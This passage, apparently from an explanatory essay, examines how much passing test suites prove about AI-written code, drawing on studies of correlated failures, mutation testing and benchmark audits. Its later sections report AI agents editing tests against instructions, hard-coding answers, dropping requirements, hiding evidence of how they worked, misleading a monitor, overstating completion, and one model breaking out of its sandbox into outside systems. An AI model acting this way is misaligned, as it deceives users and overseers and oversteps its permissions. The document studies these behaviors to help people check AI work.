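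Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating what it had done. The experiment was limited to a single problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of outside programming experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that they are useless.

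### Why failures coincide

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed mathematically how programs written independently can fail on the same inputs. They measure the difficulty of each input x by θ(x), the share of all potential programmers whose version would fail on x. The average of θ over the inputs in real use is the failure rate of a typical version.

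If a version by a randomly chosen programmer fails on input x with probability θ(x), two such versions both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Across all inputs, the rate of joint failure is therefore the average of θ², which equals the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ. If the versions failed independently, the rate would be only the square of the average. The two rates match only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee think this is unlikely in most applications.

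The invoice function shows how large the difference can be. Suppose every programmer handles 99 percent of orders correctly, but half of them mishandle the other 1 percent, where the discount is larger than the order. Each version then fails on 0.5 percent of orders on average. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0025 percent of orders. But they both fail on an average of a quarter of the hard orders, or 0.25 percent of all orders, which is 100 times as many.

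Voting therefore needs many more versions than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a typical version fails on two inputs in 10,000, and 10 percent of programmers get the hardest inputs wrong. A majority vote then needs 17 versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five under independence. If most programmers get a particular input wrong, adding versions makes the vote on that input more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee made up these difficulty figures because nobody had measured them for real software.

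The person who works out a test's expected answer faces the same hard inputs. In the invoice example, she is wrong on only 0.5 percent of orders overall, but she has a 50 percent chance of being wrong on an order that the program gets wrong. Separately written tests are therefore weakest on the inputs where the program most needs checking. A test can still catch the fault if the two wrong answers differ. If the function stops at zero and the test expects an incorrect negative total, the test fails and someone investigates. Knight and Leveson counted every joint failure, even when the outputs differed, so their figures overstate how often comparing two versions would miss a fault.

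It isn't practical to test whether two very reliable versions fail independently either. Butler and Finelli describe two versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If those failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure.

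### One model, or two

In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, asking one model for both the program and the tests means drawing twice from a population that contains only that model's answers. If the model nearly always wrongly takes the discount off after tax, then θ, the probability that an answer is wrong on a given input, is close to 1 for every discounted order, and the program and the test will nearly always be wrong together. With two different models, the rate of joint failure is the product of their θs, averaged over all inputs. This rate is lower if the models tend to fail on different inputs, but they are trained on much of the same material and given the same specification, so their failures may overlap.

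Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether programs fail independently by having twelve models solve 224 contest-style problems. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of completely correct results from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell to 24 percent when all five programs came from the same model. Asking for an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The problems had precise specifications with one right answer, so the study probably provides little evidence about mistakes caused by ambiguous requests.

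In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using programs written by agents. They used the original specification and kept the 48 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests. In a million further tests, 27 programs never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

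Using a different agent system, such as Codex instead of Claude Code, helped a little. Of the 52 pairs of failing programs from the same system, 34 failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems.

Voting in groups of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68 percent of groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of single programs. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting seems to have removed the mistakes that only one program made, but not those that two members shared.

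Faulty code can also mislead a test writer who sees it, by suggesting the wrong answer. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written and had the models write tests for them. Hiding the faulty code from the models raised the share of faults their tests detected from 14 percent to 25 percent, so most faults still went undetected. Both figures are lower than they would have been if the study had included the easiest faults.

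### What independent tests can still do

A test suite that shares errors with the program is weaker but still useful. In the Bayes example, a pass raised confidence from 70 to 81 percent when the tests shared half of the program's faults. If separately derived tests share only a fifth of the faults, they catch 72 percent of faulty programs instead of 45 percent, and a pass raises confidence to 89 percent. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the real share depends on where the expected answers come from.

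In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) hid the program from the model writing the tests and varied the other information it received. Given a short request and a plan for covering different cases, the model wrote tests that caught 2 of 30 faulty programs. Adding the full specification as a plain paragraph raised this to 27. Combining eight test suites written without the specification helped much less than providing it.

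The size of that difference is partly due to the study's design. The requests left out requirements that were in the specification, and a tester can't reliably check a rule it hasn't been given. The specification neither helped nor hurt on algorithmic problems with a complete description. Still, Haeri and Ghelichi found an even larger gap on six tasks with rules from published standards, such as the checksum in a book's ISBN. Tests based on the standard caught every fault, while tests written without it caught 32 percent.

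A person who can't read 100,000 lines can therefore put her time into the specification. She can decide what happens when the discount is larger than the order, and have a different model or an accountant work out the expected totals without seeing the code. If she draws orders at random from real sales after the program is finished, the rule of three applies again, apart from any errors left in the expected totals. She needs a new set of orders each time the agent repairs the program.

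She should also test the awkward cases on purpose, since programs tend to fail together on them and random orders may never include them. Those tests are good at finding faults, but they don't count towards n in the rule of three, because real customers place awkward orders less often than the tests do.

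## Experiments on how much test suites catch

The Bayes calculation above assumed that a test suite catches 90 percent of faulty programs. For a real suite, someone has to measure that figure, and counting the tests is a poor substitute. Two common approaches are to record how much of the program the tests run, and to plant faults in it and count how many the tests catch.

### Coverage and mutation testing

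*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. (Some tools count branches, the alternative paths through the program, instead.) The invoice function has four lines in simplified code:

```
subtotal = sum of price × quantity for every item
taxable  = subtotal − discount
total    = taxable × 1.20
return total, rounded to the nearest cent
```

The test with three notebooks and a pen runs all four, so coverage is 100 percent. It would still be 100 percent if the test never compared the result with €14.40. Low coverage is a warning, because tests can't find a fault in a line they never run, but high coverage doesn't mean the tests check anything. Coverage also can't reveal missing code. The function has no line that handles a discount larger than the order, so a coverage tool can't report that line as untested.

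Companies use coverage to filter tests written by models. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites figures from Meta's work on Instagram, where 75 percent of generated tests built correctly, 57 percent passed reliably and 25 percent increased coverage. Filtering removes a lot of useless tests, but if a filter keeps only tests that pass on the current program, it also removes any test that correctly exposes a fault in that program.

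*Mutation testing* examines what the tests check. A tool makes a copy of the program, called a *mutant*, with one small deliberate fault and runs the tests on it. The tests "kill" the mutant if at least one of them fails; otherwise it survives. The *kill rate* is the share of mutants killed.

If the tool changes the minus sign in the second line to a plus, the total becomes (14 + 2) × 1.20, or €19.20, so the test fails and kills the mutant. If the tool instead changes the last line so that it always rounds up to the next cent, the test passes and the mutant survives, because the total of €14.40 needs no rounding. The kill rate for these two mutants is 50 percent, and the surviving one shows that the suite lacks a test whose total should round down. A single pencil at €0.97 comes to €1.164 with tax, which the correct function rounds to €1.16 and the mutant to €1.17. Adding a test with that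 order kills the second mutant too.

No test can kill a mutant that behaves exactly like the original, such as one that adds up the items in reverse order. A good suite may therefore score below 100 percent.

The kill rate also takes the current program as its baseline, whether or not that program is correct. Suppose the agent has misread the specification, so that the function wrongly returns €14.80 and the test expects that amount. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives €18.80, so the test still kills that mutant. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect changes to the program's current behaviour, so it can't by itself expose an error that the code and tests share.

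### Claude's tests compared with human ones

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) compares hundreds of tests by Claude with hundreds of human-written tests from Django and Pandas, two widely used open-source projects. Claude's tests came from Extractor, an Apple software analysis tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch over several weeks. Leith directed the work but gave no detailed instructions about testing, and Claude wrote most of the tests on its own initiative.

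Leith used four measures. The first was whether each test failed once the code change that came with it was undone. The second and third used mutation testing, with deliberate faults placed only in the lines the change had touched for one, and in any relevant code the test ran for the other. For the fourth, AI agents graded the design of each test, for instance on whether it checked what it was described as checking. People then verified the defects in every test with a critical flaw.

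| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (people) | Pandas (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the code change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Planted faults killed, in changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Planted faults killed, in any relevant code the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

"Not weaker" here means that the data rule out a large gap. With 95 percent confidence, Claude's tests are at most 3.3 percentage points worse than Django's on the first measure and at most 5.9 points worse on the third. However, flaws of moderate severity were more common in Claude's tests (19 percent) than in Django's (13 percent) or Pandas's (15 percent).

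The first measure overstates how much the test suites of all three projects catch. If a change added a new function, undoing the change deletes that function, so any test that calls it fails, however little the test checks.

One of Claude's flawed tests checked a function that looks up an entry by its full path and, if that fails, eventually by part of the path. The test was supposed to show that a full match takes priority. But the list being searched had only one entry, which either method would find, so the test still passed when Leith disabled the full match.

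Leith also ran whole suites against planted faults. Extractor's suite caught 58.8 percent of them, and the suite for a similar-sized part of Django, a mature project, caught 58.3 percent. Some of the planted faults that went undetected may have changed nothing that matters. Leith warns that nobody has established how much protection against real faults a given catch rate provides. Among suites of the same size, those that catch more planted faults tend to catch more real ones, but the correlation is weak.

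A low kill rate is still a good reason to look at a test more closely. Leith found defects in five of the 42 Extractor tests with the lowest rates on either kind of mutation testing, and in none of the 25 with the highest rates.

The results apply only to Python and to recent Claude models. In Quay, a Red Hat project that stores packaged software, 10.3 percent of tests written by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7 percent of tests written by later models. Older studies that reported worse results for model-written tests may therefore be out of date.

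### Tests that print instead of checking

Agents also write temporary tests while fixing bugs. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,000 runs in which six models from 2025 attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 hardly ever wrote a test file. The other five models' test files contained 44,196 statements that print a value and only 8,796 assertions that check one.

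If a test file for the invoice function prints €14.80, an agent that reads the output may notice that the amount is wrong. But a file that only prints values will finish successfully whatever they are, so someone who later sees that it ran without errors learns only that the function didn't crash.

Writing more tests didn't clearly help the agents either. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote test files on 98 percent of tasks and solved 63 percent, while GPT-5.2 wrote them on 2 percent and solved 72 percent. Because the models may differ in other ways, Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions. When they asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it did so on more than 90 percent of tasks and solved 359 of the 500, the same number as before. When they told Kimi not to write tests, it solved 13 fewer tasks, which could be chance, although the data are also compatible with a loss of six percentage points. The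 agents could run each project's existing tests throughout.

*SWE-Doctor* (2026) replaced an agent's usual way of reproducing bugs with three more advanced test generators. The agent solved fewer issues with each of them, possibly because it stopped at a partial fix as soon as the generated test passed.

### Where the expected answers come from

Haeri and Ghelichi compared the effect of a specification on a model's tests with that of a simple reminder to be thorough. When the model had only a short request and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases, its tests caught 18 of 30 faulty programs. With the specification and one test for each of its rules, the same number of tests caught all 30. Without the instruction or the specification, the model's tests caught none, and doubling the number of tests raised that to three.

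The specification also prevented false alarms, which are tests that fail on correct code. On three tasks with less obvious rules, tests written without the specification rejected correct code in 33 percent of checks, while tests written with it never did. One of these tasks was to convert a column number into spreadsheet letters. The specification covered only positive numbers, and the correct program returned an empty string for column zero, but all three sets of tests written without the specification required an error. On functions from Python's standard library, where the library's actual behavior was treated as correct, the false alarm rate without the specification was 68 percent.

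If an agent has to make every test pass, a false alarm may lead it to break correct code. In a task about formatting durations, the specification called for "1h", but tests written without the specification expected "1h 0m 0s". Those tests caught the faulty programs but then led the repairs towards the wrong format.

Tests derived from a specification inherit its mistakes. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from the specification, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 faulty programs, although the remaining tests were all accurate. When they added a wrong rule instead, the tests still caught all 30, but 15 of the 87 tests expected a wrong answer.

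### The same wrong reading in program and tests

Finite element analysis predicts how a structure responds to forces by dividing it into many small pieces. It is a demanding test for coding agents because a wrong program can produce plausible numbers. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gave agents 17 such tasks, let them test and revise their programs before submitting them, and compared the results with those of reference programs. Of 926 completed submissions, 249 failed.

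One task was to calculate the stress in a metal that has begun to deform permanently. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, misread one of the material's parameters and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results for its tests. Its code passed those tests but failed four of the five outside checks. This is the same kind of error as taking the discount off after tax in the invoice function, but far fewer people would recognise a wrong stress value than a wrong invoice total.

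Shared errors of this kind occurred in 71 of the 249 failed submissions, or 28.5 percent. Other weaknesses were more common, and many submissions had several. In 73 percent of the failed submissions, the tests left out relevant cases. For example, one solver passed its tests on a perfect cube but failed on a distorted shape. In 70 percent, the agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have.

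Some checks were almost impossible to fail. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, wrote a test with a margin of error larger than the movement being measured, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. In 30 cases, an agent responded to a discrepancy by changing the test or its interpretation of the result instead of the program. Kimi K3 once replaced a correct expected stress value with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output.

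The percentages are approximate because AI models assigned the categories. Three AI judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases, and a fourth judge decided the rest. All 249 programs certainly failed the outside checks, which don't depend on those judgments.

Hamdi and colleagues also found that the model that was best at writing programs was not the best at writing tests. When models had to answer in a single response, without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a correct program 87 percent of the time, but only half of its tests both accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 83 percent of tests did both.

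The researchers then split the work between two agents. The tester had the specification and could run the program but couldn't see its source code. Only the tester could approve a submission. With Astra writing the programs and Fable testing them, 79 of 85 submissions (93 percent) were correct, compared with 82 percent of Astra's single responses in the earlier trials. Astra couldn't run code in those trials, so the separate tester may not account for all of the improvement.

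### How both results can be right

Leith's favourable result and these failures concern different questions. Leith's measures show whether a test fails when someone changes the program, or whether it checks what its description says it does. None of them shows whether the original program was correct. Hamdi and colleagues could determine this because they had reference programs. A suite like Kimi K3's could have a respectable kill rate, because most changes to the solver would make its results differ from the wrong answers written into the tests.

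The samples differ too. Leith drew tests from a tool that had been working and growing for weeks, while the 28.5 percent is a share of programs already known to be wrong. Shared errors occurred in about 8 percent of all 926 completed submissions. Chen and colleagues studied temporary files that older models wrote and that nobody meant to keep as a test suite.

A recent model's tests may be about as good as a person's at catching bugs introduced by later changes to a program. They are weaker evidence that a new program does the right thing, which is what the person deciding whether to accept it needs to know.

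### Faulty programs that human-made suites accept

Human-made suites also let faulty programs through. AtCoder, a Japanese site, runs programming contests in which hidden tests decide whether to accept a contestant's program. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a coding agent can write tests that expose faults in accepted programs. The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, wrote up to 50 inputs for each of 106 problems, given only the problem and one correct solution. The researchers then ran 20,375 accepted programs on these inputs.

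A program might fail a new test because the test is wrong, so Xie and colleagues checked the tests. They took the expected output from eight other accepted programs and used a separate checking program to confirm that the input obeyed the rules of the problem. This left 729 suspect programs. The researchers then dropped 125 of them because most programs in a larger sample produced the same output as the suspect program rather than the output of the eight. All but two of the 125 came from a single problem, where the eight had apparently agreed on a wrong answer. Another 15 suspect programs differed from the expected output only by harmless rounding.

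That left 589 verified faulty programs, or 2.9 percent of the sample. Four other agents, under the same checks, brought the total to 906, or 4.4 percent. The rule check was essential for the other agents because it eliminated 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the problems forbid.

The sample contained only the first 200 accepted programs for each problem, so these are not failure rates for AtCoder as a whole. The official suites are also still slightly better overall. Among programs that AtCoder had rejected, they caught 93.6 percent of the faulty ones, against 91.9 to 93.2 percent for the agents' suites. The official suites caught 1,136 faulty programs that Codex's tests missed. Each kind of suite finds faults that the other doesn't, which is a good reason to use both.

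Researchers have audited SWE-bench even more heavily. The tests for each SWE-bench task come from the change that originally fixed the problem. Developers wrote them to check that one fix and didn't have to anticipate every wrong fix an agent might try. EvalPlus did a similar audit in 2023, adding tests to two early benchmarks of short functions and exposing wrong programs that had passed the original tests.

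SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the original change modified. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran each project's full test suite on patches from three agents. Of the patches that had passed the benchmark, 7.8 percent failed. *UTBoost* (2025) fixed the software that reads the test results, which had missed some failures in the existing tests, and added new tests. It found 169 faulty patches that SWE-bench Verified had counted as passes.

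*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a form of mutation testing to strengthen existing test suites. Models first wrote tests for relevant lines of code that the existing tests didn't run. They then wrote plausible but wrong patches, looked for ones that passed the tests, and added tests to catch them. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original suites, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

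In one task, Django had to give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert non-text passwords, such as numbers. Because the test ran the faulty line, coverage would not have revealed the gap.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Strengthening a suite can also make it too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that the SWE-ABS researchers, before their main evaluation, found that some new tests in 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the original fix. They revised or removed those tests. The one-in-five figure still assumes that the remaining tests are right, which is hard to establish. Reviewers in an earlier audit examined 77 patches that behaved differently from the original fix. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4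 correct, but couldn't decide about the other 51.

The original tests were often too strict as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems with the tests or the task description in 59.4 percent of the tasks.

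In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a tool called pylint read a certain kind of annotation. The tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In a further 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. For example, the tests for one mathematical function covered three bugs, but the description asked for a fix to only one.

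OpenAI audited tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4 percent flaw rate doesn't apply to all 500. But the audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16 percent of the benchmark is flawed. A model might also pass an unfair test for the wrong reason. In one task, the description didn't ask for an option that the tests required, but GPT-5.2 recalled its name from Django's release notes.

After that audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30 percent of the Pro tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

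Wu and colleagues' SWEPatchTest benchmark runs model-written tests on many correct and incorrect patches for the same problem. In the best configuration, the tests failed on the original bug and passed on the original fix in 59 percent of tasks. They also accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one in only 9 percent of tasks. That standard gets harder to meet as the number of patches grows, but a suite is similarly run against many solutions when an agent keeps trying new ones.

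### What makes a suite informative

Someone who receives a program with a passing test suite can learn a good deal about the suite without reading the program. The most useful fact is where the expected answers came from. Tests that predate the program or follow a published standard are much better evidence than tests whose author worked out the answers from the same short request the coding agent received. It is also easy to count the assertions with a tool and discount any test that has none.

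She should also ask whether the agent used the tests to guide its work. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment with two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Among patches that passed model-written tests, 22 percent of Claude's and 33 percent of GPT-4o's failed tests that the models had not seen. After the models revised their patches using the results of the model-written tests, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the unseen tests rose to 25 percent for Claude and 36 percent for GPT-4o.

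Finally, she can have a different model plant faults in the program and see how many the suite catches. Faults based on plausible misreadings of the specification are more informative than random changes to symbols. For the invoice function, these would include swapping the order of the discount and the tax, and letting an oversized discount make the total negative. If a correct version of the program exists, she should also run the suite on that to check for false alarms.

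Planted faults can also help reveal errors that the code and its tests share, if a person looks at what the suite rejects. Suppose the agent's function and its test both subtract the discount after tax, when it should come off before. One planted "fault" moves the discount before tax, and the suite rejects it. If a report describes this change in ordinary language and gives the two totals, €14.80 and €14.40, an accountant can see, without reading any code, that the suite rejected the correct program.

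## Experiments on models that pass tests without doing the task

A mutation tool inserts faults regardless of whether the tests will detect them. But an agent that revises a program until its tests pass leaves only the faults that the tests miss. Training that rewards passing tests can make this worse.

Suppose a model in training makes 100 attempts at a difficult version of the invoice function. None is correct, but two check for the order with the notebooks and the pen and return €14.40 without calculating anything. Those two pass, so training reinforces only them.

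Researchers call this *reward hacking*. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited flaws in their tasks from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. In another study it cites, making cheating examples 1 percent of the data in an earlier stage of training was enough to cause severe cheating once reinforcement learning began.

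*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, which requires no intent to deceive, from an ordinary bug. Some programs need locks, which make one part wait while another changes the same data. If an agent forgets a lock and the tests still pass, the result is an ordinary missed bug, but removing locks because the program then runs faster and still passes is reward hacking. The resulting code could be identical, but in the second case the fault survived because it improved the score.

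The difference affects how strongly a pass indicates that a program is correct. The Bayes calculation assumed that tests catch 90 percent of faulty programs. That rate may be right for careless mistakes but far too high for faults that survived hundreds of rounds of testing.

An agent can take these shortcuts in several ways. It can fit its code to the known cases, as in the function that returns a stored €14.40. It can change the check, for instance by editing the expected total. It can also drop a requirement that no test covers, such as keeping a copy of each invoice.

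### Tests that contradict the specification

A passing test doesn't normally show whether the agent took a shortcut. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) got around this by using tests that were impossible to pass honestly. They took 103 programming-contest problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the task description. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong, as if the invoice test expected €15.40. The other version adds a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so no honest program can pass both. The researchers discarded any altered SWE-bench test that passed with the original fix or with no fix.

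The models' instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that followed these instructions would score zero, so every pass counts as cheating. The models could read and edit the test files and had up to ten submissions.

All eight models date from 2025. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50 percent and OpenAI's o3 49 percent, while GPT-4.1 rarely did. When only one expected answer was wrong, GPT-5 cheated 76 percent of the time on the SWE-bench tasks but 2.9 percent on the contest problems. The newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

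Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests, despite the instruction not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including writing code that checked for a particular test or returned different outputs for the same input.

These rates don't show how often the models cheat when an honest solution exists. A model might also suspect that a single altered answer is what the user wants, although that can't explain passing two tests that contradict each other. The models did sometimes cheat on the unaltered tasks. Zhong and colleagues read some of the transcripts an AI monitor had flagged from those tasks, and most showed real cheating.

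*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports similar behaviour in METR's own evaluations. Models from several developers got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task's setup. They seemed to understand what users wanted, because they disavowed such strategies when asked. A model's answer about whether it would cheat is therefore poor evidence of what it will do.

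Newer models still take shortcuts at least occasionally. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, which covers METR's 2026 findings, describes an Anthropic agent that exploited a loophole although its instructions forbade cheating and workarounds. Krentsel and colleagues describe a more serious case from July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to find the benchmark's solutions. These individual incidents don't show whether shortcuts have become more or less common since 2025.

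### Visible and held-out tests

*Held-out tests* are tests that a programmer, human or AI, never sees while writing a program. If the program passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones, it works less well than the visible results indicated.

Zhao and colleagues measured this gap on 30 tasks, whose reference solutions range from a 1,500-line program that reads data files to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests check them in combination. For an invoice program, the visible tests might cover discounts and refunds separately, while a held-out test might check a partial refund on a discounted order. The specification requires the combinations to work, so a correct program passes both sets.

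The study covered GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several Chinese models. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, depending on how it searched for better versions of a program. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, so the newest ones may well do better, but no model in the study closed the gap.

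The gap also widened as programs got longer. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, which means a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it doesn't predict the gap for a particular program well.

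Sparser testing may account for part of this trend. The shorter programs averaged about 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, and the longest group averaged about 45,600 lines and 54 tests, so visible tests per 1,000 lines fell from about ten to about one. The gap might widen more slowly if a project's tests grew along with its code.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out test scores reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. More often, parts of a program worked on their own but failed when combined. One database handled each type of query correctly and passed every visible test, but only 35 percent of the held-out tests, because its parts didn't share the information that combined queries need. Under Krentsel and colleagues' definition, much of the gap comes from ordinary bugs that the visible tests missed. Under either definition, the person deciding whether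 to accept the program would be wrong to rely on its visible score.

The clearest exploit came from a task to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up the answers in that table, passing 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search software, AIDE, chose the table because its visible score was higher. AIDE comes from Weco AI, where Zhao and colleagues work. Keeping whichever program scores best can therefore favour a shortcut, even without further training.

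Longer searches did not reliably shrink the gap. In an earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. After 10 steps, 26.4 percent of tasks had a program that ran faster in isolation but gave no benefit in realistic use. After 100 steps, the share was 57.8 percent. Zhao and colleagues count all these cases as reward hacking. That seems too broad, because a real improvement to one small part may not noticeably improve the whole system.

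Scores dropped more when coding agents had to build other agents. Radar Digital's *AI agents fail unseen tests, AgentSWE reveals* (2026) reports that systems scoring above 90 on the supplied examples averaged 9.9 on unseen tests. Of the 50 attempts, 20 scored zero. Fitting the examples explains only part of the drop, because some of the systems failed to run properly.

A gap can also arise when a test suite leaves out a whole category of tests. Zhao and colleagues ran their compiler tests on a C compiler that Claude agents had written under human supervision in a separate project. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out tests. The held-out score was lower mostly because the compiler accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. Its developers had used a test suite that checked only valid programs.

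### A database that didn't store its data

In a well-known recent example of a dropped requirement, a coding agent was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent made the database about six times faster, and it passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data. Lorica (2026) reported the example in November in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, citing a talk by Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

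The experiment first appeared in *The Time Is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, a May 2026 paper by several of the researchers behind *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. The benchmark generated its test values predictably from a starting number, called a seed. The agent's program kept the seed and recalculated each value when the benchmark read it. This gave the right answers and was faster than storing and retrieving the values. Real data, such as a customer's address, can't be recalculated from a seed, so the program would have lost it.

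Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to two omissions. They hadn't specified that the database must keep whatever users gave it, and they admit that it hadn't occurred to them to do so. The test values were also unlike real data, because a program could reconstruct them. Unpredictable values would expose this trick but leave other requirements unstated. For instance, a database that kept everything in temporary memory could still pass the tests and then lose it all in a crash.

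In another example, an agent had to spread work more evenly among the specialised parts of an AI model. It got a better score by sending some parts no work. This could have happened even with perfectly realistic test data, because the objective didn't require every part to be used.

A database can also pass its tests and fail in use even when the agent took no shortcut. The agent in *SpecDB* (2026) wrote a database that passed all its tests but had bugs that appeared only under realistic workloads. It then spent most of the session finding and fixing them with a standard database benchmark. Realistic data and workloads are worth having because they can expose both ordinary bugs and shortcuts.

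*AIChilles* (2026) automates part of this search. It compares an AI-optimised program with the human-written version and looks for legitimate workloads that expose hidden weaknesses in the optimised one. The method needs an earlier version to compare against, which a program written from scratch doesn't have.

*GenDB-V* (2026) tries to block a related shortcut in advance. Its agents design how a database stores information, so they could save the answers to expected questions instead of building a general solution. To prevent this, the system requires a proof that no data is lost, limits how much space the database may use, and has people audit the code for forbidden stored answers. These safeguards work only because someone anticipated the shortcut.

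### Agents' reports on their own work

An agent can report that a request is done when the code is still broken, and someone who can't read the program may rely on that report. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) tested ten coding agents on chains of 20 requests, each building on the one before. The agents completed 95 percent of requests given one at a time but only 51 percent in chains. They declared a request done once their own tests passed. When those tests missed a mistake, the next request built on broken code and was about twice as likely to fail.

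The agents may not have been hiding failures they knew about. When asked whether a piece of code was correct, they were right 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. An agent's report that a task is done may therefore mean little more than that its own tests passed. Telling an agent that its work was wrong and letting it try one repair raised completion in chains from 51 to 59 percent.

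An agent may also conceal how it did a task. Futurism describes an internal OpenAI model that was told to use particular software. The model reached its answer without that software and added code to erase the evidence.

A plausible explanation can mislead a reviewer too. In one ImpossibleBench task, an agent had to stop some code from using outdated setting names, but the altered test required the code to give an old name priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 did what the test required and described the change as backward compatibility (continued support for older software). The monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted this explanation, although the change contradicted the task.

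Checking what the agent left behind is safer than relying on its own account of the work. Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes a Microsoft system that grades agents on the records in a database after they finish and ignores what they write about their work. A person accepting a program can compare the test files with the originals and run the tests herself. She can also ask the agent to list what it couldn't do, but a short list isn't evidence that everything else works.

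### Countermeasures

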